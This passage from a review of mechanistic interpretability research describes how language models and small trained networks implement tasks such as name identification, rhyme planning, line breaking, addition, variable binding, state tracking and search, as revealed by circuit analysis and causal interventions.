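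The main route also doesn't seem unique to GPT-2 small. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* reports that in six models, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, flipping the activity along selected directions at the second "John" and the final word reversed the choice of name. Most of the GPT-2 circuit operates at these same two positions. This is evidence that the models share an intermediate variable, but not necessarily that they follow the same steps. Even within GPT-2 small, *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) found slightly different circuits for "Mary and John" and "John and Mary".

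### Comparing years

Another circuit in GPT-2 small relies heavily on MLP layers. After "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found neurons that raise the logits of years after the starting year and lower those of earlier years. The boundary moves with the starting year, as one would expect if the neurons compare the two numbers.

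Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a repeat of the analysis with a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates the MLP layers using a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In this analysis, the circuit looks less like a single comparison. One feature promoted large numbers whatever the starting year, so it raised the logit of 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another was active only for starting years from 6 to 14 and promoted numbers from about 10 to 30.

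But the Goodfire researchers selected these features for their role in a single sentence, and their transcoder reached only 59% token accuracy. The narrow ranges could be part of how the model computes or a product of the transcoder.

### Attribution graphs

Researchers at Anthropic applied cross-layer transcoders to a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the company released in October 2024. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, analysed one prompt at a time, in three stages:

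1. They built a replacement model, in which a transcoder with 30 million features stands in for the MLP layers. They kept the original model's attention patterns for the prompt, and added a correction wherever the transcoder's output was wrong.
2. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. With attention fixed, this is essentially the feature's activation multiplied by a connecting weight. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, it contributes 2. The result is an attribution graph, which they pruned and simplified by grouping similar features by hand.
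3. They changed groups of features in the original model and checked whether other features and the output responded as the graph predicted.

The last stage is essential because the graph describes the replacement model and is only a hypothesis about the original. The graph also doesn't show why an attention head attends where it does. In the indirect-object circuit, the S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend, so this kind of graph would miss the second step of the procedure.

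### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by identifying the state and then its capital, or by using a memorised link between the two cities.

The graph contained both a two-step path and a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". In the two-step path, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

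That swap is strong evidence for an intermediate variable, because the model gave an answer that fits neither Dallas nor its usual associations. Each step may well be a lookup, since nothing about the word "Texas" lets a model calculate its capital. But chaining two lookups is more efficient than storing a capital for every city. The swap doesn't measure how much the direct connections contribute without intervention. Lindsey and colleagues found several such parallel routes in almost every prompt they investigated.

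### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, which suggests that the model didn't wait until the last word to consider rhymes. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the choice of "like", which sets up the comparison.

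When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, steering changed the final word only when they applied it at the line break. Changing one variable thus changed several later words coherently, which a rule that picks a rhyme at the end of a line couldn't explain.

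Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed the others, or the model may not always plan. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) found no such planning in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Steering at the line break affected the next word but not the rhyme. To check this without transcoders, Jacopin replaced the whole residual stream at the line break with activations from a poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

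Model size may explain part of the difference. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. These also did little planning in rhyming couplets, but the largest could plan over shorter distances. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". The largest model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while those with up to 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". Ablating the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely. These results fit the idea that planning improves with scale, but the evidence for planned rhymes still comes mainly from one proprietary model.

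### Counting characters to break a line

Many documents have a maximum line width, so a model that predicts their text must also predict where the lines end. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42, which leaves room for the word "tin" but not for "aluminum".

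Gurnee and colleagues used an attribution graph to identify the quantities a model uses to judge whether the next word fits on the current line. The model estimates the number of characters in the current line and the width of earlier lines, uses these to estimate the space left, and compares that with the length of the next word. The researchers had first tried patching and probes without a graph, but made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities.

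The model represents the number of characters in the current line as a position along a curve that twists through six dimensions. Ten features cover overlapping stretches of the curve, such as 35 to 55 characters and 45 to 65. An attention head rotates this curve against a similar one for line width, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the width. One head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model combines several heads with different offsets. It represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in perpendicular directions, so a weighted sum can determine whether the word fits.

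Replacing the activity on the curve with the average for a different count changed whether the model predicted a line break. Ablating the curve's six dimensions substantially hurt the model's predictions only where a line break should come next. This is strong evidence for a composed procedure, because the same comparison works for every line width, so the explanation doesn't need a separate rule for each.

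A programmer could describe these steps in a few lines, but the network carries them out only approximately. Probes for the character count were typically off by about five characters, and many attention heads share the counting. The model also seems to check mainly whether its most likely next word fits, rather than moving probability to the line break from every word that is too long.

### Compared with toy networks

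Nobody trained GPT-2 small specifically to identify indirect objects, or Claude 3.5 Haiku to count characters, so these cases are better evidence than modular addition that training on ordinary text can produce composed procedures.

Circuits in language models also provide clearer evidence of reuse than the modular addition network, where each frequency had its own neurons. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that the three languages largely shared features for finding opposites and for smallness. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in each language.

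Circuit analysis has explained less of language models than of the network Nanda and colleagues studied. They could write formulas for most of that network's neurons and test every pair of numbers. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published only successful cases. Even in those cases, they say they captured a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The examples show that such procedures exist in language models, but not how common they are.

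Generalisation is also harder to test. Researchers know which sums an addition network has seen, but a sentence about Dallas and Austin may well have been in Claude's training data. An attribution graph for one prompt resembles the trace of a single run, which many different programs could have produced. Swapping Texas for California extends the evidence to a few other runs. The line-break study covers more cases. Gurnee and colleagues tested the model on a wide range of prose at 28 line widths, from 15 to 150 characters, and it adapted to all of them by the third line.

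## How language models add: algorithm or heuristics?

Researchers have studied addition in largely the same language models, but some concluded that the models run a program and others that they rely on heuristics. Researchers can also test addition more completely than rhymes or state capitals, because there are only 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. They can run a model on every pair and record how each neuron responds.

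The open models in these studies treat every number up to at least 361 as a single token, so they receive 226 as one symbol rather than three digits and have to produce the whole answer in one step. They therefore can't write the answer one digit at a time and carry, as children learn to do.

### Neurons for ranges and remainders

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. They gave the models prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and patched in activations from other calculations to find the parts that determine the answer. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the "=" position, where MLP layers in the second half of the network produce the answer. In the 8-billion-parameter model, this circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96 across the four basic operations.

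About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5%, were enough to answer correctly. One of them fires on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it slightly raises the logit of the right answer, 158. Other neurons respond when one of the numbers is even, when the result has a particular remainder or pattern of digits, or when both numbers are the same. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such rule, counting a match if more than 60% of the relevant inputs overlapped.

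Nikankin and colleagues tested these labels with two ablation experiments. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on prompts that fit the rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and usually by less on other prompts. In the second experiment, switching off neurons for the rules that apply to each prompt reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons for rules that don't apply. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than an algorithm or a memorised table.

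The ablations show that the neurons matter for the inputs their labels describe. But a bag of heuristics differs from an algorithm because its rules are unrelated, and the ablations don't show that these rules are. A neuron in the modular addition network would also look like a narrow rule if someone examined it alone, because it responds to numbers at regular intervals.

The rules also did little to explain the model's mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers and found that slightly more heuristic neurons applied to the prompts the model got wrong, the opposite of what would be expected if the errors came from missing rules. Together, the neurons promoted the right answer a little less strongly on those prompts, but the comparison doesn't show why.

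However, they found no sign that an algorithm replaces the heuristics later in training, as happens in grokking. In Pythia-6.9B, the final set of neurons developed gradually between steps 23,000 and 143,000. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage they tested.

### Numbers on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) also examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama 3.1 8B, but started from how the models represent numbers. In GPT-J, a Fourier transform of the activations for the numbers 0 to 360 showed strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Activations along one direction also rose roughly linearly for the numbers 0 to 99.

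They combined these patterns into a generalised helix, in which increasing numbers move along a line and around several circles. They used circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and chose 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10. For example, 37 is at positions 1, 2, 7 and 37 on those circles, respectively. Nine values describe each number, with two coordinates for each circle and one for the line.

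To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they ran it on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activation with one for the right number. The table shows how much this raised the logit of the right answer:

| Replacement for the first number's activation | Rise in logit |
|---|---|
| The model's own activation for the right number | 8.34 |
| The helix, with nine values | 7.21 |
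| The four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The nine directions with the most variation | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect. This is strong evidence that the helix carries most of the information about a number that GPT-J uses when it adds. The helix worked less well for multiplying by 1.5, where the nine directions with the most variation did better, so the model may represent numbers in other ways too.

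Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that the models add by rotating the helix, much as small networks do in the Clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads bring both numbers to the "=" position, MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. At some layers, the nine values of the sum's helix described the relevant activity better than the 27 directions in which that activity varied most.

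The evidence for the rotation itself is weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines two helices into a third. Finding a helix for the sum doesn't identify that step, because the Clock, the Pizza or a table of sums could all produce one. They acknowledged that the models might use the Clock together with other methods. The sum's helix also had less effect in Llama than in the other models.

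*Convergent Evolution* (2026) adds another reason for caution by reporting that language models can represent numbers similarly while differing fundamentally in functional structure. In models trained from scratch to add, the representation that developed depended on how the tokenizer splits numbers. If an answer takes several tokens, the model has to compute sums modulo 1,000 and develops circular representations. If it takes one token, several strategies work, and the optimiser affects which representation develops.

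### A rough size and an exact last digit

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used an attribution graph to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59. They found three main paths. Two use the sizes of the numbers, one more precisely than the other, to estimate that the sum is near 92. The third responds to a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. Together, the estimate and the final digit give 95.

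The graph also contains features for particular pairs of inputs, such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". The model needs an intermediate step like this because a neuron that only adds up its inputs can't recognise a sum directly. Suppose a neuron receives f(a) from the first number and g(b) from the second, and is active when f(a) + g(b) is positive. Then:

[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)].

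If the neuron is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive. At least one bracket on the right must then be positive, so the neuron is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. It therefore can't respond to every pair that adds up to 5 without also responding to a pair that adds up to 4 or 6. Claude's features for pairs of last digits avoid this limit by working as a memorised addition table for single digits.

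When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the size estimate stayed mostly intact and the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, though the same pattern would give 92, so the researchers warned against reading too much into the exact digits. Claude's own explanation was that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is not what the graph shows.

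The pair features also work outside explicit sums. One, for "6 plus 9", was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 1959 to the journal's volume number gives the year of publication, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" features with "9 plus 9" features, the model predicted 1998 instead. This is good evidence that the model reuses an intermediate step, even though that step is a lookup.

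The researchers described the paths as heuristics. Each gives only part of the answer, but together they form a complete procedure, because the last digit and an estimate that is off by less than 5 determine any sum. Claude follows this procedure only if the paths work for nearly all pairs of numbers, and the graph for a single sum can't show whether they do.

### Months, weekdays and a shared addition module

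Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, looked for the same mechanism across several tasks. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, even though it represents the months on a circle and could move six places around it.

They tested this by transferring activity between questions. Patching the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Patching from a question about months into an unrelated sum made the model output the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in more than 60% of cases. Month questions with totals of 9 and 21 produced different numbers, although both totals correspond to September. The model must therefore represent the total before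 reducing it to a month.

The addition takes place mainly in the MLP layer of layer 18, which works with circles of six periods. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains the method with 6 + 8. For each circle, the module needs only the remainders of the two numbers:

| Period | Position of 6 | Position of 8 | Position of the sum | Numbers from 1 to 100 that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
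| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | All even numbers |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4, 9, 14, 19 and so on |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 4, 14, 24 and so on |
| 20 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 14, 34, 54, 74, 94 |
| 50 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 14, 64 |
| 100 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 14 |

On the circle of 10, each step is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 8 is at 288. These angles add up to 504 degrees, which is one full turn plus 144 degrees, the position of 4. The module does the equivalent on all the circles in parallel, without carrying digits from one to another.

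In principle, the circle of 100 alone would be enough, but the smaller circles help the model distinguish neighbouring numbers, as the extra frequencies do in the modular addition network. When Feucht and colleagues switched off two neurons that track whether a sum is odd or even, the model gave more probability to answers next to the right one.

They traced most of the layer's contribution to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total. Switching these off lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in the layer lowered it only to 86%, mostly because of errors on sums of two large numbers. The 28 neurons fall into separate groups, one for each period. Each neuron pushes the result in a particular direction on its circle, and the combined push of a group points to the sum's remainder.

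This helps explain the multiplication that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate. Llama's neurons each compute two weighted sums, pass one through a nonlinear function and multiply the results, so the limit on neurons that only add doesn't apply. In one neuron for the circle of 5, one weighted sum responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the other responds when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of five. About 17 of the 28 neurons divide the inputs this way on the calendar and clock tasks. In ordinary addition, both weighted sums in every neuron respond to both numbers, so the explanation is less clear for 6 + 8.

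Feucht and colleagues also tried to change the model's answers by moving the sum on the circles. They used ordinary addition to find the directions that make up the circles, then set them to a different total while the model answered questions about months, weekdays and hours. The answers shifted to match the new total, but the researchers had to make the activity on the circles ten times its natural size. They suggested that these features alone may not fully override later computation, and Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete". The transfers between questions used natural activations, so they are better evidence that the model has an internal total than the steering is that it uses these particular circles.

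The unexpected answers that were 100 too high are further evidence for the circles. All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. An algorithm that uses only these circles could not distinguish the two numbers, but a neuron that promotes results between 0 and 30 could. Feucht and colleagues had not predicted this error and were surprised by it. They suggested that questions about months never require the model to represent hundreds.

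The researchers studied only one model and didn't explain how it turns 14 into February. The model often seems to fail at that step. When it gave the wrong month, as it did for twenty months after October, the researchers transferred its internal total to an ordinary addition problem, and the model still produced the right number in 63% of attempts. One would expect this kind of error from a procedure with separate stages, in which many questions share a late step that can fail.

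### Are the heuristics parts of an algorithm?

The two accounts may describe the same neurons at different levels. Nikankin and colleagues would classify a neuron that responds to multiples of five as a remainder rule. The neuron gives little information about the answer alone, but within its group in layer 18 it helps compute the remainder for every pair of numbers. If one formula with different periods describes all the groups, the groups meet the earlier requirement that a short description should generate the rules.

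This reconciliation works best for neurons that detect remainders. It can also cover many rules about the last digit, which is the remainder after division by 10. Some range rules may be slow waves, which are high over one stretch of numbers and low over the next. But a wave with a period of 100 that is high from 150 to 180 should also be high from 250 to 280, and the neuron for 150 to 180 isn't described as repeating. Claude's features for numbers beginning with 9 or 95 don't fit a few simple waves either. An algorithm based on the six circles would need something like a range rule to distinguish 14 from 114.

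The reconciliation is also weaker for operations other than addition. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were not important for the other three. The helix also explained multiplication less well than addition. A model could add with a compact procedure but multiply and divide with a collection of separate rules.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether three Llama models use the same neurons for arithmetic written as symbols, word problems and Python code. In Llama 3 8B, they labelled 596 of the important neurons shared by all three formats with rules about the remainder of a sum, and 387 with rules about its range. Keeping only the shared neurons in the later MLP layers preserved nearly all of the model's performance on addition, while removing them severely damaged it.

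Naganna and colleagues then took calculations that a model got right in one format but wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction, and 80–85% in multiplication. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none. They concluded that such failures come from different activity in a shared circuit, not from different circuits.

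The ablations support this kind of reuse better than the copying does. Some of the shared neurons are in late layers, where the answer is already present, so copying their activity may transfer a finished answer. The same neurons could also belong to a bag of heuristics that serves all three formats. Only 54% of the shared neurons used for addition were labeled with exactly the same set of rules in each format.

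A similar combination of simple signals can fall well short of an algorithm. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked seven Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The number 110 is about 92 times 1.2, but a metre is 100 centimetres, so 1.2 m is slightly larger. The models did well when the two quantities were far apart and much worse when they were close.

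When a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model compared metric lengths that were close together, two coarse signals, which number was larger and which unit was larger, explained 76% of the variation in its preferences. The actual lengths on a common scale explained about 4%. Swapping the number and unit differences from one question to another also changed the answers more predictably than swapping the two converted lengths.

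Those differences could support an exact method, because on a logarithmic scale, adding the difference between the numbers to the difference between the units shows which quantity is larger. But when Sasaki and colleagues used the precise differences to predict the model's preferences in close cases, the predictions explained only 6% of the variation. The model seems to have suitable intermediate variables but to combine them too crudely. Showing that a group of neurons tracks useful quantities therefore doesn't establish that it runs an algorithm, because it must also combine them accurately enough to give the right answer.

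### Predicting errors on unfamiliar numbers

High accuracy doesn't settle the question either. Llama 3.1 8B got 98% of the 10,000 sums right in Kantamneni and Tegmark's test, but its training data may have contained most of them. Transformers trained specifically to add and subtract multi-digit numbers reached 99.9999% accuracy in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024), so Llama's errors don't show that transformers can't learn a general method.

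*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) derives a formula for how accuracy should change as numbers get longer if a model uses the same method throughout. The formula fitted two models but failed completely for Gemini Pro. When the prompt required all the models to work through the digits with a fixed algorithm, the formula fitted Gemini Pro too. Gemini Pro may therefore use different methods for different lengths when the prompt doesn't specify one. This test predicts only how often a model makes mistakes. The accounts of Llama should also predict which wrong answers it gives, and those can reveal more than its accuracy does.

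To test them, researchers could choose a model with public training data and set aside three-digit sums that rarely or never appear in it. They would fit the circles using other sums, then use the circles to predict the model's most likely wrong answer to each sum they set aside. For example, 147 and 347 have the same position on all six circles. If the model answers 147 + 286 with 423, which is 10 too low, it should also tend to answer 347 + 286 with 623. Disabling the neurons that track whether a sum is odd or even should produce answers that are off by one, however rare the sum was in training.

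If the model adds using a list of separate rules, its errors should be less regular. It might get 147 + 286 wrong but 347 + 286 right because different range neurons apply. Researchers could give both accounts the same number of adjustable values and count how many of the model's wrong answers each predicts exactly on unfamiliar sums. If the circles predicted more, the remainder neurons would be parts of an algorithm. If the list predicted more, the circles would explain how the model represents numbers, but not how it chooses its answers.

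## Variables, state and search

Programs written by people store values under names, update a record as events come in, repeat steps and search through alternatives. Researchers have looked for circuits that do each of these things, mostly in small networks trained for the purpose. The results therefore show what training can produce but not what language models usually contain.

### Following a chain of assignments

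Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer on short programs. Each line gives a letter either a digit or the value of an earlier letter, and the last line asks for the value of one letter:

```
b = 7
d = b
k = 2
j = k
w = j
#w:
```

Here the answer is 2, because w leads to j, j to k, and k to 2. The lines about b and d are distractors. The real programs had 16 assignments and chains of one to four steps.

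For the first 800 training steps, the model learned only that the answer is a digit, and it was right about 12% of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56% as the model learned two heuristics, answering with the digit on the first line or the digit on the second. These often worked because the researchers had favoured long chains, which tend to start near the top. In the example, the first-line heuristic wrongly gives 7. Accuracy began to climb again at about step 14,000 and ended above 99.9% on unseen programs.

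Wu and colleagues traced how the final model finds the answer by changing the digit at the end of a chain and patching activations from the altered program into the original. If the 2 becomes a 5, any position where the patch makes the model answer 5 must be carrying the value. In the example, the value would move from the "2" to the "k" in "j = k", then to the "j" in "w = j", then to the query. Attention heads make these moves in successive layers, starting at about the middle of the network. For chains of four steps, the researchers lost track of the value after the second position, so their account of those chains is less complete.

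The residual stream came to work much like a computer's memory, which has addresses and contents. One set of directions holds the name of a variable, and a separate set holds a digit. Swapping only the digit directions between programs had the predicted effect in 92% of cases, and swapping only the name directions had the predicted effect in 87%. The model also used the same attention head for the second and third steps of a chain, though it could have used a different head for each.

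Unlike the Othello network, which keeps track of its whole board, the model doesn't seem to keep a full list of variables and their values in one place. Linear probes at the ends of lines recovered at most 31% of the assigned values. The model also can't simply ignore the distractors, because a transformer processes the earlier lines without access to the query. It more likely works out each line's value at that line's own position.

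The trained model still uses the first-line heuristic. When the answer is on line 1, the earliest layers move the digit straight to the final position. The general mechanism overrides this heuristic only when the heuristic would give the wrong answer. The modular addition network, by contrast, lost its memorised solution. A model can therefore contain a general procedure and still use a narrow rule whenever that rule works.

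### Replacing a loop with a few layers

A program usually tracks a changing state with a loop that takes the current state, applies the next event and stores the result. Recurrent networks can do this directly, because they apply the same weights after every input. A transformer runs each layer only once and usually has far fewer layers than its input has events.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that a transformer can do without the loop if the state has a finite number of possible values. They call a solution a shortcut if the number of layers it needs grows more slowly than the length of the input. For parity, one layer is enough. Attention counts the 1s, and the MLP computes whether the count is odd.

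The general shortcut combines the events before applying them to a state. With eight shuffles of five objects, the first layer combines neighbouring shuffles into pairs, the second combines the pairs into fours, and the third combines the fours into one shuffle with the effect of all eight. The result is the same as applying the shuffles one by one, because grouping them differently doesn't change their combined effect as long as they stay in order. A hundred shuffles need only seven layers, because each layer doubles the number combined and 2⁷ is 128.

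A fixed number of layers is enough to solve some problems, including shuffles of three objects, for inputs of any length. Shuffles of five objects almost certainly need more layers as the input grows, because otherwise two classes of circuits, TC⁰ and NC¹, would be the same. Most researchers believe they are different, but *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) still treats this as an assumption.

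### Two ways to track a shuffle

These proofs show what transformers can represent. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) examines what they learn, by training GPT-2 and Pythia models to give the arrangement of three or five objects after every shuffle in a sequence of 100. Each model learned one of two procedures.

The associative procedure combines shuffles in blocks of doubling length. To detect it, Li and colleagues changed the first shuffle in a sequence, then restored the original activations in one layer for every position up to a chosen point. In some models, the number of positions they had to restore to recover the original answer roughly doubled from layer to layer. They found no sign of a step-by-step loop, which would have increased that number by one per layer.

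Other models used a procedure the researchers call parity-associative. These models first compute whether the combined shuffle takes an odd or even number of swaps, which rules out half the possible arrangements. They then identify the right one among the rest by combining blocks. Some of their early attention heads attend to the odd shuffles, which must be counted to find the parity. When the researchers patched activations between the two stages, the models gave answers with the wrong parity, as predicted.

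The same model could learn either procedure depending only on the order of its training data. GPT-2 models were split about evenly between the two, while pre-trained Pythia models tended to learn the associative procedure. Training a model on parity first made it more likely to learn the other procedure.

Causal tests separated two procedures for the same task, which is evidence against the strongest form of the claim that circuits underdetermine programs. Li and colleagues caution that the signs they tested for are necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses either procedure. The parity stage is hard to classify because it gives only part of the answer, like a heuristic, but its rule is exact for every sequence. The later stage looks less like a clean algorithm, and the researchers suspect that it may rely partly on memorisation.

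### Climbing a tree

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, studied a transformer trained on a simple kind of search. It received the connections of a 16-node tree in shuffled order, along with the root and a goal at the end of one branch, and had to output the path from the root to the goal. The transformer had six layers with one attention head each, and it found the correct path in 99.7% of unseen trees.

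A search down from the root may have to try several branches, but each node has only one parent, so there is only one route up from the goal. The model uses this by working upward. Suppose the tree contains the connections 1→4, 4→9 and 9→12, where 1 is the root and 12 is the goal. The first layer copies each parent to its child's position, so the position of 12 also holds 9. The next layers start from the goal and look up one parent each, going from 12 to 9, then to 4, then to 1. Since 4 is just below the root, the model outputs 4. Induction heads work almost the same way, but they copy what came after a match instead of what came before it.

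Five layers remain after the first, so the model can climb at most five levels in this way. To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced a head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant level above the goal. If the head passes on only that node, the swap should not hurt performance. For paths of up to five connections, the model performed almost as well after the swap.

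The model uses two other mechanisms for longer paths. It climbs from several other nodes in parallel, stores the partial paths at positions the task doesn't otherwise need, such as commas, and joins them. Patching these positions had little or no effect for paths of up to five connections but a substantial effect for longer ones. The model also uses a heuristic that favours children of the current node that have children of their own. This helps it avoid dead ends when the goal is still far away, but the heuristic can't choose between two branches that both continue.

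Whether this model runs a program or a heuristic therefore depends partly on how far away the goal is. The researchers analysed the mechanism in detail only for lists that start with the lowest connections, but they saw similar mechanisms with other orders.

### Planning in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) analysed a recurrent network that had learned the game by trial and error. The network runs three convolutional layers three times before each move and carries its internal state over to the next move.

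That state consists of 96 grids, called channels, which correspond to the board. In a "box right" channel, high activity at a square means the player will push a box from that square to the right. Suppose a box has to go down two squares and then right two. The "box down" channel is active at the first two squares of the route, and the "box right" channel at the next two. Researchers can read the plan from these channels without training a probe.

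To build a plan, the network first activates squares next to the boxes and the targets. Small grids of weights then extend each path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a path turns mainly when it can't continue. Walls produce negative activity, which spreads back along a failed path and erases it, so an alternative can replace it. When two directions are active at the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

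Taufeeque and colleagues tested several parts of this account. Clearing the memory of the 59 channels that hold paths lowered the network's success rate by 58%. Clearing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10%, while clearing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41%. Editing the box channels made the network take a different action, chosen by the researchers, in 86% of attempts. When the researchers turned the negative activity at a wall positive, the network kept trying to plan a route through the wall.

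The most revealing test concerned path length. The network usually takes the shortest route, which could be because it compares lengths or because it extends paths until one connects and takes that one. The researchers gave it two unfinished plans, one 13 squares long and one 7, each with two squares missing, and it chose the longer. When the longer plan had three squares missing and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter. The two explanations would have been hard to tell apart by watching the network's ordinary play.

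Much of this account comes from weights that apply to every input, unlike the evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme in advance. Four other copies of the network, trained separately, developed similar channels and weights. But the account doesn't explain how the network switches between boxes to save steps, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan.

### Shortest paths in graphs

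Graph neural networks keep a vector for every node of a graph and update it using the vectors of neighbouring nodes. He, Jenne and colleagues (2026), in *MINAR*, automated the search for circuits in such networks. They first trained one on the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which finds the shortest distance from a source to every other node. At each step, every node v looks at its neighbours u and updates its distance:

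d(v) ← the smallest value of d(u) + length(u, v).

The method found a circuit of 10 connections among 18,240. Run alone, the circuit had an error of 0.0545, slightly below the full network's 0.0578, and removing it raised the error to more than 21,000. The result is unusually complete, but the network's design and training made this algorithm easy to learn. Its layers already took a minimum over neighbours, and training penalised unnecessary weights.

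They then trained a network to output both the distance from the source to each node and whether the node is reachable. A textbook program would use breadth-first search for the second question, spreading outwards from the source one step at a time. The network instead multiplied its internal distance by −0.29 and added 2.65. Unreached nodes keep a very large starting distance, so their result is strongly negative. The network classified every test node correctly, but the formula turns negative once the internal distance exceeds about 9, so it should fail on nodes reachable only by a very long route.

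A third network learned seven textbook algorithms at once. The circuits for the three algorithms that use the lengths of connections in a graph overlapped strongly, as did those for depth-first search and two tasks usually solved with it. This suggests that training reuses parts between related tasks. But the network's test accuracy on depth-first search was only 36%, so the shared parts don't form a correct program for every task.

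### Longer problems than in training

A programmer's loop works for any number of repetitions, so problems longer than those in training are a good test of whether a network has learned anything similar. Li and colleagues' models tracked shuffles perfectly up to about the length of their training sequences, but their accuracy dropped abruptly beyond that. The associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than the others did.

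For parity, Liu and colleagues traced such failures to unfamiliar numbers of 1s. In 100 random bits, the number of 1s is nearly always between 35 and 65, so a network that counts them and looks up whether the count is odd has little chance to learn the answer for 10 or 90. Their transformers were less accurate on unfamiliar counts, even when the sequence was no longer than in training, while recurrent networks stayed perfect.

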